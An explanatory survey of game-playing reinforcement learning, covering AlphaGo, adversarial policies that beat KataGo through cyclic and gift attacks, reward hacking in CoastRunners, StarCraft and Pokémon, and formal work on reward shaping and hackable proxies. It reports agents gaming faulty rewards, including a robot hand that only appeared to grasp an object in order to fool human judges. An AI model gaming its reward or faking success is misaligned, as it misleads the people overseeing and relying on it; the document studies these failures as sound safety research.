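The most famous move in computer Go came from the earlier AlphaGo, in its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016. On move 37, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's stones, a move called a shoulder hit. Teachers tell players to use it only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In Silver's account, some Go players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, recalls that they spent the next hour or two trying to work out the move's purpose. Silver credits the move with winning the game, though the effect of one move is hard to isolate.

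AlphaGo had learned to predict the moves of human experts before it played move 37, so the move is not an example of learning without human games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a person playing it. AlphaGo could still choose the move because a separate network, which had learned from self-play, estimated who would win. Someone who had correctly predicted that AlphaGo would win would probably not have predicted this move.

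The poker program Libratus, which defeated leading professionals in 2017, also made good use of an option that experts had dismissed. Noam Brown, who led its development, explains in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that people size their bets relative to the pot, the money already at stake. With $100 in the pot, a player might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling bold. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Opponents with the second-best possible hand could spend five minutes deciding whether it was bluffing. The professionals lost the match even though Brown's team gave them a record at the end of each day of every hand Libratus had held.

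Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, who did often bet everything for no reason. That association led them to reject a strategy that works with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs. The princess in Dubey and colleagues' game misled people in the same way. Brown says very large bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

### What people learned from the programs

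In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that professionals made significantly better moves after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, which may partly explain the improvement.

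The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a natural experiment that provides stronger evidence. Korean players who had no access to the new Go programs during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger professionals improved much more than older ones.

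These results depend partly on how the researchers measured quality. If a program rates the moves, a player who memorises the ones it rates highest will score well, with or without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people are copying it. Copying can still make someone a stronger player, even if they don't learn the reasons behind the moves.

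Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They developed a method for extracting these concepts from its network and chose positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions and got better at solving similar ones. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack but can learn. The experiment had only four players and tested them on concepts they had just studied, so it can't show whether they became stronger in ordinary games.

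### "The Bitter Lesson" and the innateness objection

These programs became the standard evidence for a broader thesis about AI research, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, presents in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from general methods that can use more computing power. He names two, search and learning, and takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

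The chess example is less clear than he suggests, because Deep Blue also relied on expert knowledge to judge positions. AlphaZero fits the thesis better because it learned its own way of judging positions. It beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same programs. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he objects to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa". He traces what a system can do to four sources: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules, the tree search and a convolutional network suited to the board. Its designers also built in the fact that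 a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original.

Marcus notes that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no rules and no tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate. He guesses that DeepMind tried it on Go and that it failed. He also argues that success at two-player games with no chance and no hidden information is weak evidence of how well a method will do at other tasks. Each kind of task may need its own built-in machinery, such as an understanding of other people's minds for games that involve alliances.

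The two sides agree on most of the facts but dispute which assumptions are worth building in. Silver and colleagues themselves list the rules, the board shape and the symmetries as knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton accepts convolution and search as general methods. Marcus proposes building in ten assumptions, including objects, places, paths and causes. Sutton would leave out space, objects and symmetries, among other things, because he thinks the world is too complicated for our simple ideas about it.

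Some of the evidence from Go supports Marcus, because design choices made by people improved the program's play. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network that is easier to train with many layers added over 600 rating points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600.

Other results show that some of the built-in knowledge was unnecessary. AlphaZero did without the rotations and reflections, even for Go, and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. But it used 5,000 specialised chips to produce its training games, so the symmetries may still have been useful to a program with less computing power. A later DeepMind program, which played Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, looked ahead using a model of each game that it had learned instead of programmed rules.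 It still relied on a built-in search. These programs therefore support a narrower claim than "tabula rasa" suggests: in games like these, a learner can do without human examples if people provide a good learning method and a clear definition of winning.

### Beyond games

In 2017, Silver and Hassabis hoped that methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's could help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the much larger claim that AI systems will soon learn mainly from their own experience, because human data can't take them far beyond what people already know.

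Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more while training against the checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. AlphaProof is closer to the first AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero, because it began with human examples. As in a board game, an exact rule determines whether each of its attempts succeeds.

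In 2026, Dharna and colleagues pointed to uses of reinforcement learning in running data centres, controlling plasma in fusion reactors and designing computer chips. These uses extend learning by trial and error, but they don't show that AlphaGo Zero's full method works outside games. In each of them, engineers can measure much of what they want. Silver and Sutton concede that the earlier game-playing systems never moved from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

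Silver and Sutton propose to make that leap with "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences rather than from an expert's opinion of what the system did. Expert opinion can hold a system back. Judges who shared the usual view of shoulder hits would have marked Move 37 down. With grounded rewards, a health assistant might earn reward when its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity improve. But resting heart rate is a proxy for health, and medication can lower it without making the person fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward whenever users are dissatisfied, as people change a target when they notice someone gaming it, but they acknowledge that this would not guarantee that the system does what people want.

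### Why Go offered no shortcut

DeepMind did not have this problem with Go because it could reward exactly what it wanted, a win under the rules. The program got nothing extra for capturing stones or playing moves that looked sensible. Any move that leads to more wins is better, however strange it looks, so Go has no counterpart to the shortcut in the two-route calculation.

The training environment was also exact. Go is defined entirely by its rules, so the program trained on the same game it later played in matches. A simulated robot can exploit errors in the simulator's physics that would be useless in the real world, but Go has no physics to simulate. The program could only place a stone or pass, and neither action gave it access to the scoring software.

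Even so, the designers had to take some care to keep the reward accurate. Human players often stop before they have settled every boundary and agree on which stones are dead. Human scoring rules give no clear result when a program stops before the boundaries are settled. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a scoring rule that gives a definite result for any final position, and used the ordinary Chinese rules in matches.

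To save time, the program resigned training games that it estimated were clearly lost. If an estimate was wrong, it would record a loss in a game it could have won, and then train on that mistake. To guard against this, DeepMind had it play 10% of the games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would come in winnable games.

Because the rules of Go determine the winner exactly, a program can't be rewarded for a game it didn't win. But self-play can still miss some kinds of positions, and later programs trained in much the same way had a serious weakness in positions they rarely encountered.

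## The losing positions that superhuman Go programs did not see

If a Go program misjudges some kind of position, so does its opponent in self-play. Training then gives neither side an incentive to steer the game towards such positions, so the weakness can survive millions of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat it.

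KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. It learns and searches much as AlphaGo Zero does, with some extra inputs that Wu hand-coded. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 128 simulations per move it plays better than any human, and with 4,096 it plays far better. Many enthusiasts and professionals had practised against it, but apparently no one had exploited the weaknesses that the second program found.

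### Training against a single opponent

An adversarial policy wins by making a particular opponent play badly. To train one, the researchers froze KataGo so that it couldn't learn from its losses, and had a new network, which they call the adversary, play against it. The adversary played randomly at first. It could make the same moves as any player, placing a stone or passing, but it could also run KataGo's network on any position.

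AlphaGo Zero's search models the opponent as replying the way AlphaGo Zero would. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to choose the opponent's replies, so it could find moves that work against KataGo but fail against a beginner.

A random player almost always loses to KataGo, so it has very little to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more deeply.

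The first adversary, reported in 2022, won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the areas KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rule, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones. Its network had predicted a win by about 134 points on average when it was one move away from losing by about 86. Two human players would probably have agreed that the stray stones were dead and counted the game as KataGo's win, so this attack seems to exploit the scoring rule more than a lack of skill at Go.

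The attack took only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games, but it was easy to stop. After the researchers programmed KataGo not to pass while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the patched program, and this time the adversary learned to capture stones.

### The cyclic attack

Stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, whether a group can escape capture.

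In a typical game, the adversary plays poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. From about move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring. For more than 100 moves, KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, but it plays elsewhere. At move 189, the adversary closes the last escape route. Wang and colleagues' Go expert thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.

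KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The researchers call this the cyclic attack because the ring forms a cycle.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

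The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout. Its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's, though some of the same researchers later lowered this estimate to 10%.

Deeper search helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. However, an adversary trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to play out, with an average of 8.4 moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, even a billion simulations per move weren't enough. At 10 million, a single move already takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

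The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at about the level of a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search still assumed that human opponents would reply like KataGo.

### Other programs, and a person without a computer

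The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the same server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat almost any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 simulations per move. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable.

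Pelrine's wins show that the attack is a general strategy, because a memorised sequence of moves would have failed as soon as a program replied differently.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared positions containing a complete ring of stones with copies in which they had changed a stone or two to break the ring. The change hardly affected the score, the best moves or which groups were safe, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

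The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from a position. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, differed strongly. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on rings. Changing a stone in a position where the ring was already broken had no unusual effect on these channels. But differences between the two versions first appeared in earlier layers, so the error may start there and become most visible at layer 26.

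In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack, Wu suggests that KataGo might count liberties by having each stone pass a running total to the next. Its convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points at each step. A stone that receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own would pass four to the west. This gives the correct total for a line of stones, where the counting stops at the ends, but a ring has no ends, so the count can continue around it and include the same liberties again. After two full circuits, a ring with five liberties would appear to have ten, and KataGo would treat a group in danger as safe.

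This hypothesis fits the experiments with broken rings. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. However, KataGo receives liberty counts as a hand-programmed input, so simply miscounting liberties in the current position can't be the whole explanation. The network also has to predict whether a group will survive the coming fight, and the double counting may affect that prediction.

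### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with dangerous rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions of KataGo that used a moderate amount of search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training and two other defences would also withstand new attacks.

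| Network under attack | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the network's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 10% | 97% | – |
| After 5 months of training on rings | 13% | 47% | – |
| After 12 months | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| After 17 months | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
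| Vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

Each row of the table reports a different adversary, so the table doesn't show that more training on rings made KataGo weaker against them. The adversary that attacked the 17-month network won 35% of games against the 12-month network at 65,536 simulations, more than the adversary in the 12-month row.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries but not the newest one. A separate adversary, with less than 5% of the defended network's compute, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder, but it also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the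 defended version at 4,096 simulations.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The researchers trained it through self-play, and it beat professionals in two of three games. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations without further training. After training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 simulations. This is weaker evidence that an attack takes little compute, because the adversary had used more than four times as much compute in total as the transformer. Tseng and colleagues also describe another group's network, which combined the two designs and handled rings better but remained vulnerable.

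### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found the gift attack, which doesn't use rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then tries to recapture. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents the recapture, so the adversary keeps a key point and rescues a group that had looked dead. The attack won 91% of games against the 12-month network at 512 simulations, and training the adversary took 6% of the compute used to train the network.

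KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its inputs mark the moves the rule forbids. But when Wu examined the network, its predictions in these positions didn't change with the version of the rule in force. In a reply to *Beyond the Board*, he points out that this rarely matters and that similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. The disaster is only two or three moves away, so search corrects the network's error more easily than it does in positions with a ring. After KataGo trained on examples, the same adversary won none of 200 games.

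During training, this adversary also found a shortcut, dragging games out to the 900-move limit, where the software normally scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it might stop in positions that counted as wins only because the game was incomplete, so they gave every game that reached the limit a reward of −1. The share of stalled games fell from 59% to 22%. Stalling could still score better than a crushing defeat, which could bring a reward as low as −1.35. The stalling stopped when they lowered the reward for it to −1.6.

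### Why self-play left the gap

Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. If a program lost every such game, learning a correct rule that won them all would raise its win rate against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 50.1%, a gain of less than one Elo point. Training therefore barely rewards replacing a simple rule that works everywhere else. The adversary, however, produces rings in nearly every game. After Wu added rings to KataGo's training, the program's judgement of many of them changed dramatically within two months, which also suggests that it had lacked examples.

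The defended networks handled the rings they had trained on but failed on variants that people find no harder. Rarity alone doesn't explain why the repairs were so narrow, because a network with a general rule for counting each liberty once should handle long rings as well as round ones. The defended networks probably learned many special cases rather than the general rule. Wu notes that rings come in an enormous number of combinations of size, liberties and surrounding groups. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them, and little of what the network learns from them seems to carry over to rings.

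The network's design may make that rule harder to learn. Wu thought it more than 70% likely that convolution and scarce data together were the main cause. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness, so a network doesn't need convolution to have it, and they consider self-play a likely remaining cause. But their transformer had relatively little training, and they leave open whether a much deeper one would do better, so convolution may still contribute.

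Any person who can beat a professional can also see when a group is about to be captured, because beginners learn this first and build everything else on it. KataGo became superhuman without reliably learning it. Its rating measures average results against opponents who don't target its weaknesses, so it doesn't measure worst-case performance. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but the result shows that high average skill doesn't prove a system has the basic concepts a person of that skill would have.

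Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A program fails it if, at any point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. Every network they tested failed, even when the person taking over was an amateur. Against the cyclic attacks in their main examples, the amateur only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

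## The boat that circled instead of finishing the race

KataGo had a serious weakness even though its training rewarded what its designer wanted, which was winning at Go. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the reward itself was wrong.

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI used this score as an agent's reward because they assumed a high score would reflect a good race. They had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems race.

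*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. The agent turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. According to Clark and Amodei, completing the course normally could not have earned as much.

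The agent did not assume that a race is meant to be finished, and nothing in its reward taught it that. It did not need a flaw in the simulator to end up circling. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent probably would not have circled on a track without a lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, so a designer can't judge a reward without also examining the environment.

### An invented race

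The post gives no point values, but a made-up example shows how circling can score more than racing. Suppose a lap takes 100 seconds and earns 30 points, while a circle in the lagoon takes 8 seconds and earns 3. In the time of one lap, the boat can complete twelve full circles and earn 36 points, 20% more than the lap earns. If the targets took 12 seconds to reappear, only eight circles would fit, earning 24 points, and racing would score more.

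A bonus for finishing does not reliably stop the boat from circling. Suppose that crossing the line earns 20 extra points and ends the race. With 100 seconds available, completing the lap now earns 50 points, compared with 36 for circling in the lagoon. With 300 seconds, the boat can circle for 200 seconds, collect 75 points, and then complete the lap for another 50. If there is no time limit, each further circle adds 3 points, so the boat can always score more by delaying the finish.

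### When extra rewards are safe

Designers often guide an agent towards a distant goal by adding small rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. It caused trouble well before CoastRunners. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

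Klassen shows the problem with a simpler bicycle that moves forwards or backwards along a line. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step away from the goal, going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

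Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer first assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. A state is a complete description of the situation, such as the boat's position and which targets are standing. When the agent moves from one state to the next, it receives this bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

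γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, they count in full. Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the bonuses then add up to:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes: every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the path is a closed loop, s₃ is the same state as s₀, so the total bonus is zero.

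The best policy stays the same for a related reason. Suppose every attempt eventually reaches an end state, and the designer sets Φ to zero there. The total bonus for an attempt is then −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent takes. Every policy's average reward changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

When γ is below 1, a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t. The middle terms still cancel, leaving γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first term shrinks towards zero as the attempt goes on, so although a single loop may earn a small bonus or penalty, the total over a whole attempt still depends only on the starting state.

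Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The designer can still give the agent plenty of guidance, because the rule allows any potential. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the total reward the agent can still expect from each state, for example by using the state's distance from the goal.

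Reappearing targets break the condition. After one circle of the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and all three targets are standing again. A potential-based bonus would add up to zero over that circle because the state is unchanged, but the agent has gained 3 points. To meet the condition, the game would have to take a point away whenever a target reappeared. If the targets had never reappeared, the boat would not have circled endlessly, but it might still have made long detours to hit them all.

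DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This explains the circling but makes the original set-up sound better than it was, because OpenAI's agent received only the game's score, which contained no separate reward for finishing. Replacing the targets with a potential-based bonus would have given every policy the same total reward, leaving the agent nothing to learn. A potential-based bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the existing reward, but someone still has to supply a correct reward.

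### When two rewards disagree

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975. People now summarise his observation as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The CoastRunners score was probably a fair measure of how well people raced, because a person who races well passes many targets, but it stopped being a fair measure when an agent trained only to increase it.

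Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea a precise form. They write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward, and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The two rewards form a hackable pair, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

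Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one while lowering the other. In the invented race, switching from the lap to the lagoon raises the score from 30 to 36 but lowers the number of finished races from one to zero. If no such change exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth twice as much. A proxy that ignores differences in value by giving 1 point for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really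 worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act partly at random. The earlier proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, though each room is really worth 1 point. A policy that always cleans just the attic earns 1 point under both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic one time in ten. It averages 0.1 points under the proxy but is really worth 1.1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

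Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions at random), two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same total. Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so small changes to policies that tie under one reward can make the two rewards rank them in opposite orders.

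The result still holds even if we exclude policies that score badly on the proxy or policies that act very randomly. But if the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every reward can form a non-trivial unhackable pair with another reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently.

So a proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward almost always misranks some pair of them. The theorem doesn't show that the mistake is large, or that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Training passes through a limited sequence of policies, which may not come near the misranked pair. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would count against the dishwashing reward.

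They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does. They cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results are weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

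Later researchers have tried to make the definition more practical. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that it is too restrictive to separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones, and that a definition should also specify how low the true reward must fall before behaviour counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the original definition to a set of two policies: a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. A guarantee is much easier to obtain for such a small set, but it covers only those two.

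### Enemy shields, moving water and a robot hand

The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields grow back were exploiting a loop much like the boat's in the lagoon. Their designers rewarded damage because a reward for winning alone makes most of the battles too hard to learn, as *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. According to *SMAClite* (2023), the benchmark scales the reward so that destroying the whole enemy team should earn at most 20 points, but agents can exceed this maximum when health or shields regenerate. Suppose there is a single enemy with 100 points of health and 100 of shields, and only damage earns points. Killing it straight away earns 20 points, but stripping its shields three times before killing it earns 40. The shields return only after the enemy has spent some time out of combat, according to *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward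 in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so the agents had to hold back and give up immediate reward. Subtracting points when shields grew back would have removed the gain from this loop, just as subtracting points for riding away does for the bicycle.

The *Pokémon Red* agent that stayed near moving water and flowers was rewarded each time for a new image, rather than repeatedly for the same event. Whidden's program stored a shrunken copy of each new screen and gave a reward only when the current screen had no close match in the store. In principle the agent would run out of new screens, but independent moving elements can combine in a huge number of ways. Ten elements with four possible appearances each, for example, produce 4^10, or about a million, different screens. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because an agent rewarded for novelty could spend forever watching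 a television that shows random noise. In StarCraft, the designers could have subtracted the regrown shields, but here the mistake was in what counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold so that the program ignored small changes in the picture. Dharna and colleagues suggest that giving an agent more abstract information, such as the presence of flowers rather than their pixels, might only lead it to seek another kind of meaningless novelty.

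A person watching the boat, the soldiers or the *Pokémon* player would soon have noticed that something was wrong. Clark and Amodei therefore suggest having people evaluate an agent's behaviour, and they think a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. They also suggest learning from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to complete the course. That would probably have worked for the boat, but an agent that only imitates people is unlikely to find strategies they have never considered. Another proposal is to infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but they warn that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving it as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

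In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human judgement to train an agent, in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount. The agent began with random movements. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips of its behaviour and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the system inferred a reward from these choices. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The judges saw it from a single camera angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The reward was faulty because people ordinarily assume that a hand which seems to close around an object is holding it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

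Human judgement is therefore another proxy, and its accuracy depends on what the judge can see and understand. Human judges would probably have caught the circling boat, which was obvious on the screen, but they missed a failure that was invisible from the camera's position. Skalse and colleagues argue that rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable by their strict definition, although they acknowledged in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually avoided hacking in practice. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

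## Hide-and-seek: inventions and physics errors in one training run

The boat circled because the game's score rewarded the wrong thing, but other shortcuts come from flaws in the environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The agents developed both welcome inventions and unwanted tricks during the same training.

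### The game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The walls and rooms stay fixed during a game, but their layout changes from game to game. Three to nine movable boxes and two ramps are scattered across the floor. The agents are spheres that can push themselves along, turn, grab a nearby object, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

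A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earns any reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders earn +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. No agent earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

Both teams train by self-play, so each improvement by one team gives the other a new problem. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, because the competition produces increasingly hard tasks that nobody had to design.

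### Six strategies in order

| Team | Strategy | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building | About 110 million |
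| Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock every unused box before building | After 380 million |

The counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues say that in the standard set-up the hiders needed 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to learn to lock the ramps away.

Most of these strategies are useful only because of an earlier one. A seeker gains little from a ramp until there is a shelter to climb into, and it has little reason to ride a box while it can still drag a ramp. To ride a box, the seeker also has to bring it to the locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and steer it to the shelter, and it may get no extra reward until it sees a hider. This long sequence probably helps explain why box riding took another 270 million games to appear.

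The sequence also depended on the training conditions. When the researchers used much smaller batches of experience for each update, the hiders never learned to defend against ramps. When the layout varied less, the agents learned fewer strategies. On an open floor without walls, the most advanced strategy a lone hider learned was to run away with a box as a movable shield.

### Which strategies the designers wanted

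The researchers had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts, according to Quanta Magazine. They expected locking the ramps away to be the final strategy and were surprised by box riding, which they named "box surfing". In its announcement, OpenAI describes some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported".

Surfing works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box can grip the box and push itself forward, and the box moves with it. A real person couldn't do this, because they would have nothing outside the box to push against.

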